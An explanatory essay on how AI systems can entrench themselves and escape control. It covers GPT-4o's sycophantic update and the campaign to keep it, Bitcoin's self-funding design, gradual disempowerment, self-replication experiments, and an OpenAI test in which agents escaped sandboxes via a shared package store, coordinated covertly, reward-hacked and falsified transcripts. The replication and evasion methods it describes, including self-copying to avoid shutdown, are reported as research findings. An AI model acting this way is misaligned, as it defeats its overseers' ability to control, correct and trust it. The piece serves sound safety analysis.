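A system can influence its operator by supplying the measures that the operator uses to judge it. Winner's example is computer-marked testing in American schools, which could record only what pupils could express by filling in squares with a pencil. Many high-school seniors spent much of their time practising for the tests, and teachers worried that writing skills were declining because the tests did not include writing. An official at the testing organisation said that if the College Board did not test writing, schools would not value it. The scores were accurate, but schools that relied on them gradually stopped pursuing good writing, which they had wanted.

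A system can also bring in revenue, which pays for staff whose jobs depend on the system and gives the department that runs it more influence over the organisation's decisions. Revenue is often good evidence that customers value a product, but it doesn't reflect harm to people who don't pay, and it is poor evidence when customers regret what they bought, as some gamblers do.

Staff can lose the skill to manage without the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. They also get little practice at a task they must perform when conditions are unusually difficult. The more reliable the machine is, the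 less practice they get. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of supervisors would rely on skills they had learned by doing the work themselves, and that later generations would have no chance to learn them.

There is some recent evidence from medicine that staff can become worse at working without a system once they have it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline, such as a change in the patients. But a hospital that saw this result would have a new reason to keep the AI.

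Finally, people can become attached to a system. A manager may be fond of a project she started, or customers may protest when a company withdraws a product they love. This gives the operator a reason to keep the system even if it is unprofitable and easy to replace.

A remedy for one channel may not fix the others. Regular practice would help the doctors keep their skills but would not correct a misleading test score.

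### How leaving becomes too expensive

All four channels can lead to lock-in, in which leaving a system costs more than staying even though another choice would have been better at the start. Suppose a system costs its owner 2 a year more than it is worth. Leaving means retraining staff, moving records and replacing everything others have built around the system. This costs 5 if done in the first year, and the cost rises by 40 per cent each year after that. The manager looks three years ahead, so she compares the cost of leaving now with three more years of losses.

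| Year | Cost of leaving now | Cost of staying three more years | Her decision | Years of losses that leaving would have to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6 | Leave | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6 | Stay | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 6 | Stay | 4.9 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 6 | Stay | 6.9 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 6 | Stay | 9.6 |

She would leave in the first year but not in the second, so if she takes a year to discover what the system really costs, she will never leave. Each decision to stay will be correct by her three-year standard, but after ten years she will have lost 20, when she could have left at the start for 5.

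This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, and it suggests two ways out. One is for the manager to look further ahead. If she looked five years ahead, she would still leave in the third year, when leaving costs 9.8 and staying costs 10. The other is for the owner to slow the growth in the cost of leaving. If it grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 40, a manager who looked three years ahead would have two years in which to leave, and at 4 per cent she would have five.

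That growth rate is partly a design decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2002 study by Pei-yu Chen and Lorin Hitt, who found that how hard it was for customers to switch varied substantially from one online stockbroker to another. Wu also cites Barbara Engels's argument that customers who can't take their data with them become tied to a platform and lose bargaining power. A builder who profits from that dependence may have little interest in making it easier to leave.

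Leaving the system may get easier over time, for instance when a competitor offers a good replacement that reads the old files. The example leaves out this possibility.

### GPT-4o and its flattering update

GPT-4o is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI published its reasons for several decisions about the model, and researchers collected what users wrote about them. OpenAI, which both built and ran GPT-4o, released it on 13 May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, by Wu's count. The analytics firm Appfigures, quoted by Wu, estimated that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22 per cent on the day OpenAI announced the model and reached a record $20.3 million that month. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to value GPT-4o, but these figures do not show that revenue decided what happened later.

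The clearest failure involved the measures used to train a model. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update included a new reward for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

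Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its human testers (Willison 2025, in *2nd May 2025*). The A/B tests were not an independent check on the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to produce responses that users liked and the tests also measured whether users liked them. A more flattering model could score well on both.

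But the measures misled OpenAI for only a few days, and it was still able to correct the mistake. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

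### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

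*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people had spent a long time learning its quirks and had built their working methods around them, so switching would take effort even if GPT-5 was better. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how many users were attached.

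The protest influenced the company. When it announced the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It added that this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users' attachment to GPT-4o had therefore helped to keep it available for another six months.

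OpenAI presented reduced emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, then made later models warmer after users complained. This could be reverse adaptation, or it could be a company listening to its customers. A friendly manner need not make people dependent, and OpenAI may have thought it could make its models warmer without increasing emotional reliance. Its public posts do not show which explanation is right.

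VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one researcher's more alarming view that the campaign was evidence GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. Wu's larger study of 61,846 posts gives this some support. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it. But 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative, a reason people might give for keeping any useful product. Nothing in either study suggests that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service. Training on user approval could have made people fond of it without any such aim.

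OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Wu found that #keep4o posts then reached their highest level in the eight months studied, but this time OpenAI did not give way. If the volume of protest had determined OpenAI's response, the company should have been more likely to reverse its decision in February than in August. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that its newer models now offered what users had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

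Campaigners disputed that figure. According to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), they argued in one petition that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. They had a point, because a company that chooses the default model also affects how many people use the alternatives. The low usage figure supported what the company already wanted to do, but it does not prove that demand was low.

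According to ITHome, the company also faced pressure in the opposite direction from seven lawsuits, filed together in November 2025, that accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations.

### What OpenAI still controlled

Throughout, OpenAI kept the model weights and ran GPT-4o on servers it controlled. It decided which model people got by default and who could choose another. In September 2025, it began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. It also chose when each group would lose access. Most ChatGPT users lost the model in February, but business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

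Software developers kept access for longer through OpenAI's programming interface. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a technology blog post, gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

The campaigners' requests became more modest over time. They first wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. They then asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, which would have ended the company's power to shut it down. Later they asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. ITHome reports that the company had not responded by October 2026.

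OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o in the practical sense, because it could still direct, modify and shut down the model. It misjudged what it was releasing in April 2025, and in August it chose to keep a model it had meant to retire. Both events were signs of the model's influence on the company, but OpenAI still shut the model down in the end.

### Bitcoin, which pays people to run it

Bitcoin has no single operator who could make such a decision. It is a shared record of payments kept by thousands of computers around the world. People called miners compete to add the next batch of payments to the record by running large numbers of calculations. The winner receives newly created bitcoins and fees from the people making the payments, and the competition starts again.

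The computer scientist Ralph Merkle argued in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016) that Bitcoin was the first example of a new form of life. "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive," he wrote. Each miner can switch off her own machines, but she would lose the income and the network would carry on without her. Miners buy machines to run Bitcoin, whereas a worm uses computers without their owners' permission, which gives the owners a reason to remove it.

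The software also adjusts when miners leave. To keep the pace at about one batch every ten minutes, it makes the calculations harder or easier roughly every two weeks. If half the miners quit, batches will take about 20 minutes until the next adjustments make the calculations easier. Each remaining miner will then win about twice as often as before. So when some miners leave, the others have more reason to stay, as long as the price of bitcoin doesn't fall too far.

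China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, when it had recently accounted for nearly half of the network's computing power. Total power fell by about half in a few weeks. It recovered by around the end of the year as miners moved abroad or others took their place, attracted by the payments that miners receive from the network. Bitcoin continued to process transactions throughout.

Merkle's further claim that nobody could change or stop Bitcoin is an exaggeration, because its participants can change it if enough of them agree. In August 2010, someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins. Developers released a corrected version within hours, and enough miners adopted it to erase the false coins from the record. Agreement is much harder to reach now that so many people have money at stake. Miners are also paid in bitcoins, so they would have little reason to continue if demand for bitcoins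 collapsed.

Bitcoin shows how revenue can keep software running without a plan or an operator. It doesn't show that the software can choose new goals or manipulate anyone, or that an AI agent could earn enough to pay for its own computers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could lose control of their future to AI without any system escaping or disobeying an order.

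One argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even between elections, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI could do most of their work more cheaply, companies and governments would depend less on people. Some oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because a government that gets most of its money from oil has less need to keep taxpayers satisfied.

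People would still have votes and legal rights, but Kulveit and colleagues think these would become less effective. Companies that made their money with little human labour could use it to influence laws, and governments that depended on those companies would hesitate to restrain them. AI systems might also produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what people want. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, and any company or country that held back would lose ground to its competitors. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence or even meet their basic needs.

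Critics reply that if AI systems obeyed their owners, the owners could tell them to look after human interests, and voters could use their own AI advisers to spot the danger and organise against it. On this view, disempowerment would require something more, such as disobedient AI or a small group seizing power.

This is a serious objection, but it holds better for some people than for others. Owning AI systems would protect the owners, while someone who had lived on wages and owned almost nothing would depend on the owners' goodwill or on laws passed before her bargaining power disappeared. Good advice would also do little to help a company that knew it was handing over too many decisions but expected to go bankrupt if it stopped while its rivals continued. Companies and countries in that position would have to agree to stop together.

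Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion also depends on AI replacing people in almost every important role. If institutions still needed people for even a few essential jobs, those people could bargain by refusing to do them. Partial automation might then shift power between groups of people without taking it away from people altogether. The argument describes how control could disappear gradually, but we can't judge from it how likely that is, because no society has yet been able to manage without most of its people.

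## Can AI agents now copy themselves and run without an operator?

Bitcoin keeps running because people earn money by running it. An AI agent, which is an AI model that can use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, might instead find its own computers to run on. In tests up to October 2026, agents broke into computers and installed working AI models on them, and some of those models then did the same to other computers. But the researchers had told the agents to do this and had deliberately left the computers easy to break into. Nobody has publicly shown an agent that spreads on real systems and keeps itself running without an operator.

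### What an agent would need

To keep running without its operator, an agent must rent computers or break into them. It then has to install a working copy of itself and, unless it steals everything it uses, earn enough to pay its bills. It must also avoid removal and adapt to changes, such as a hosting company closing its account.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a scenario in which AI agents acquire money and computers, multiply, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR suggested that the agents could make money from e-mail fraud and hide by running on many small groups of computers. It found no decisive obstacle to such agents becoming very numerous, but it based this on reasoning about future models rather than on a test.

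Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to independence into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks on computers and accounts that a person provides | Ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the machine or account it runs on |
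| 3 | Set up new copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Test and install changes to its own code and methods | Removing copies faster than it makes them, while its methods keep changing |

An agent at the second level can have plenty of money and still disappear when one hosting company closes its account. An agent at the third level, like a worm, must copy itself faster than its copies are taken down.

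To reach the second level, an agent's expected income has to cover the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, making payments and repeating failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for the other expenses.

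Freelance work pays better, but agents have been unreliable at it. In a 2025 benchmark, an agent called Manus succeeded at only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. At that rate, an agent taking $200 jobs would earn an average of $5 per attempt, and it would have to keep finding clients despite failing nearly all of them. Newer models probably do better, but Qu and colleagues still see little evidence that agents can support themselves for long, partly because small early mistakes build up over a long task. They add that agents can get worse at things they could already do when they try to improve themselves.

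An agent that earns enough to cover its own costs may still depend on its developer. If all its copies share one wallet, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money, but he can't do this if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps its own wallet but pays the developer part of its surplus. He would then profit from the copies, which gives him a reason to release them even though he could not stop them by cutting off their funds.

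### Copying the model or only its instructions

An agent consists of a model and the files that contain its instructions, record what it has done and connect it to its tools. The model's weights are by far the largest part. A model with 122 billion weights takes up 244 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which takes nearly five and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second. The copy also needs a powerful computer to run on, and the agent may not be able to access its own weights, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on guarded servers.

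*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on LessWrong, considers an agent that copies only its instructions and memory to a new machine, without the model's weights. The copy then uses a model that a company already offers over the Internet. The instructions and memory can be small enough to email. The GPT-4o personas described earlier needed people to carry their prompts from one conversation to another, whereas this kind of agent would do the copying itself.

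If an agent's copies all use a model hosted by one company, that company can stop them by recognising and closing their accounts, wherever the copies' files are stored. The agent could prepare for this by opening accounts with several companies or by switching to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But a copy running on a different model might follow the same instructions differently from the original.

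The essay also discusses Moltbunker, a project that promised agents a place to run outside any person's direct control. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but it is plausible that a working service of this kind will appear within a year. Such a service would make agents harder to remove, though they would still have to pay for it.

### The first tests

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested some of their models on parts of the replication process in 2024 and early 2025, and concluded that the models could do only a few of them. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built 32 systems from different models and asked each one to set up a separate, running copy of itself on another device. They gave each system access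 to the device, along with software that prompted it to plan several steps ahead, but did not explain how to make the copy.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. Success rates rose from one attempt in ten for a model with 14 billion parameters to seven in ten for one with 123 billion. Each system had only ten attempts, so some of the 21 that failed every time may have been unlucky. A system that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

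Pan and colleagues mainly used open-weight models because a copy that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop if OpenAI turned them off. Their systems therefore copied their own weights, but did not have to earn money or hide from anyone. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on what appears to be an earlier paper by the same group, notes that that paper's system copied its weights and supporting software and recovered from errors, but did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

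The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took the opposite approach with RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills that replication requires. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that seven leading models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a hosting company's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That is a generous measure, because an agent that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts also meets it. AISI itself warns that success on all the parts would not guarantee success on the whole. An agent that has to complete ten steps in a row, and succeeds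 at each 90 per cent of the time, will finish the sequence in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

### Palisade's chain of copies

At Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown tests, Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence, including the break-in. An agent started on one computer and had to break into another, get login details, and install a model there that could answer questions. The researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness in the target, which had no further defences. A single prompt explicitly told the agent to break in and replicate.

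Some agents refused, and Air and colleagues left those refusals out of their success rates. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it makes some models look more dangerous than they were in the test. The last column below counts every refusal as a failure.

| Model | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
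| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of its attempts, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent. Each model made 36 attempts without refusing, and the difference is much too large to be luck.

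Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead. Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 81 per cent, but the model it installed had a success rate of only 19 per cent at the same task.

Qwen3.5-122B was better at breaking into the target than at setting up a copy of itself. In the attempts it did not refuse, it gained full control of the target 64 per cent of the time, but the second agent it started to do the copying found the model's files only 26 per cent of the time. This fits AISI's finding that models struggled most with installing copies.

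To keep spreading, a worm needs its copies to copy themselves too. Air and colleagues restarted successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack new targets, each with a different weakness. The copies succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one more. A worm might still spread at that rate if it has many vulnerable targets and nobody notices the failures, but each failed break-in gives defenders another chance to discover it.

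In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in turn. It received one prompt at the start, and each copy passed that prompt to the next. The researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next target at a fixed address. They ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, although the last copy was working and could have continued. This shows that an unattended chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

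### A worm that works out its own attacks

The Morris worm could break into machines only by the methods Morris had programmed, so fixing the flaws it exploited would eventually stop it. In June 2026, researchers in Toronto described a worm that uses an AI model to work out how to attack each machine it finds. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the researchers tested the worm on an isolated network and withheld some details to prevent misuse.

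Patching a flaw protects a machine only if this worm can't find another way in. The worm also runs its model on the machines it takes over. Its victims pay for the electricity and computing power, so it doesn't need to earn money to cover those costs.

The researchers tested the worm on a network they built themselves, so they did not measure how it would do on a network that its owners were defending. The worm would also need machines powerful enough to run its model, and most household devices are not.

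### Fifteen television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which examined whether models could replicate on cheap household devices. It concluded that small models might be months away from doing so. The evidence came from separate experiments with different models, but some press accounts made the results sound like one achievement.

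In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar machine. To test whether cheap devices could run a larger model together, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma4-26B between them. Each box handled two of the layers that make up the model, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, a short e-mail of 400 tokens takes about 17 minutes.

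The spreading took place in a third experiment, on eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. On each device it reached, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left remote access to the devices open without a password, and they described the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

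No model in the study copied itself from one household device to another. The models that could reliably complete the sequence were too big for the devices, and the models that fit made too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which Saxton (2026) quotes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

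Saxton's own experiment shows that the smallest models are still far from reliable. He put a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls some of his lights and heating, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

However, small models can improve without retraining. Centrum.cz reports that when each generation of Qwen3.5-9B copies passed the next one notes on what had gone wrong, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

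### Could defenders keep up with a slow replicator?

Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices would spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. According to Centrum.cz, setup on a new device took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. If the number of copies doubled every five days, one copy would take about 85 days to become 133,000, roughly as many as a large network of hijacked devices could hold.

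Defenders might use that time to clean devices faster than the replicator could infect them. La Nouvelle Tribune reports the study's figures for Mirai, malware that took over cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016. When Internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no warning. If the cleaning happened at a steady rate, these figures correspond to takedown rates of about 0.18 and 0.096 per day.

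A population that doubles every five days grows at a rate of about 0.139 per day. It would therefore shrink if providers quarantined infected customers, but continue to grow if they did nothing:

| Doubling time without removal | Growth rate per day | With quarantine | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.231 | Grows | Grows |
| 5 days | 0.139 | Shrinks | Grows |
| 8 days | 0.087 | Shrinks | Shrinks |

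The calculation makes optimistic assumptions about the defenders. Mirai disappeared from a device when its owner restarted it, but a replicator that saved itself to the device might survive a restart. Internet providers would also have to recognise the infection, and a customer whose television still worked would have little reason to report one. Still, the calculation shows that a replicator with no central off switch could die out, and that Internet providers could determine whether it does.

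### Reasons for doubt

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought Palisade's results would look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Nobody was monitoring Palisade's targets, but a company that watches its outgoing traffic ought to notice an unexplained transfer of hundreds of gigabytes.

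This is a good reason not to treat 81 per cent as the chance of success against a real company, but it is less reassuring about other targets. Kimwolf, which is ordinary malware, infected more than two million devices. Most were Android television boxes, some of which leave the factory with remote access already open. In July 2026, AI agents also broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

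An agent can sometimes avoid sending the large files itself. In some of Palisade's tests, agents found the weights on Hugging Face's public website and downloaded them from there, though nobody had suggested it. The download is just as large, but it comes from a site that many developers use every day. Models of a given size are also getting better. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control of the target in 36 per cent of attempts and never installed a working copy. Its successor of the same size gained full control in 81 per cent and installed a working copy in 13 per cent.

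Computing power remains a serious obstacle. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a network as large as Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but that their combined computing power would be no more than that of about 40 Nvidia H100s, the processors used in AI data centres. To get more, a replicator would have to earn money to rent it or break into data centres, where people are more likely to notice. But it would not need much computing power to be a nuisance, since ordinary malware does plenty of damage on the same devices.

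The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI system escaping on its own. Criminal use may well come first, but a criminal who releases a replicating agent may be no more able to recall it than Morris was to recall his worm.

### How good is the evidence?

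Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. If a study was inadequate on any of these, they classed its evidence as "speculative".

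The review found only two studies of autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence "speculative" overall. Its ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of replication. The review was out of date on this subject by the time it appeared in 2026, because it covered only AI systems available up to mid-2025, before Opus 4.6 existed.

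Palisade's tests fill one gap by covering everything from the break-in to a copy that makes further copies. They are probably still poor evidence of whether the results hold outside the laboratory, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to answer that question for the most dangerous abilities. The most convincing test of a replicator would be to release it on the Internet and see whether anyone could stop it. Stronger evidence will therefore have to come from better-defended test networks or from an incident.

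### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues told the agents to replicate, so their tests measured only capability, not propensity. The refusals give a little evidence about propensity. Opus 4.6, which was better at the task than GPT-5.4, was also more willing to do it, refusing in 4 of 40 attempts compared with 46 of 82 for GPT-5.4. But many of the prompts presented the task as a competition, a benchmark or authorised security work, and an agent that accepted one of them might have refused an openly criminal request.

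In a few laboratory studies, researchers have tested whether agents replicate without being told to. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another device so that it could keep pursuing its goal. Air and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite 2024 work by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

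So agents have sometimes tried to replicate without being told to. In each of these cases, though, researchers had built a situation in which copying was possible and useful, much as in the shutdown and blackmail experiments. The results show what can set off an attempt, but not how often attempts would occur during ordinary work.

Ordinary instructions can also lead to hostile behaviour that nobody asked for. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which groups of Claude agents shared a virtual machine, each told to rewrite a system in a different programming language. The agents began attacking one another to compete for space. They were not replicating, but an agent in a similar conflict could have a reason to keep a copy of itself elsewhere.

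An agent doesn't need an inclination to copy itself if a person instructs it to. Palisade's researchers gave one prompt to one machine, and each copy passed it to the next. Outside a laboratory, a determined or careless person would also need to give the prompt only once. Refusals offer limited protection, because people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

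## What have AI agents done against their builders' wishes on real systems?

In the replication tests, researchers told agents to break into machines set up for the tests. During 2026, agents also broke into the computers of real companies without being told to. In the best-documented cases, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and their operators could switch them off once they knew what was happening, though finding out sometimes took months.

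The researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration. In the plain sense of these words, an agent breaks in when it enters somebody else's system, and breaks out when it gets past the limits its operator has set. After a full escape, it would keep running where its operator couldn't reach it. Infiltration would give it lasting, hidden access inside an organisation, possibly the one that runs it.

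### A test with impossible tasks

The largest incident began at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do.

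OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no Internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, called Artifactory.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent that had days to work, rarely gave up and could not solve a task honestly had a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat.

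The other main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from what they published.

### How isolated agents found one another

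The agents had begun using Artifactory to communicate two months earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the Internet through Artifactory, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the Internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity.

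On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then agents had administrator access to Artifactory, and they used it so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, set up a fresh copy and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered.

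The fresh copy contained none of the old messages, but within about a day agents were communicating through it again by writing messages in the names of folders they created. The agent that started the main board had decided its task was impossible and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

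Removing the messages did not remove the tendency to look for such a channel. When OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by using tools they were not meant to use, and that this had become more common during one of the training runs.

### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw. Although OpenAI wasn't running such a check, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it.

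One agent with a large budget of computing time became a coordinator and assigned work to many of the others. Some agents built altered versions of the programs they had to attack. Others investigated the scorer or looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, and these all appeared to be small tests of the technique.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so the coordinators recruited agents that had little time left, or that had already seen a calculated flag and expected to fail. One of these agents, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

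The agents preserved their shared tools and information but treated individual runs as expendable, which is probably not how an agent with a strong drive to survive would reason. They may have learned this behavior in training, since OpenAI had rewarded agents for collaborating.

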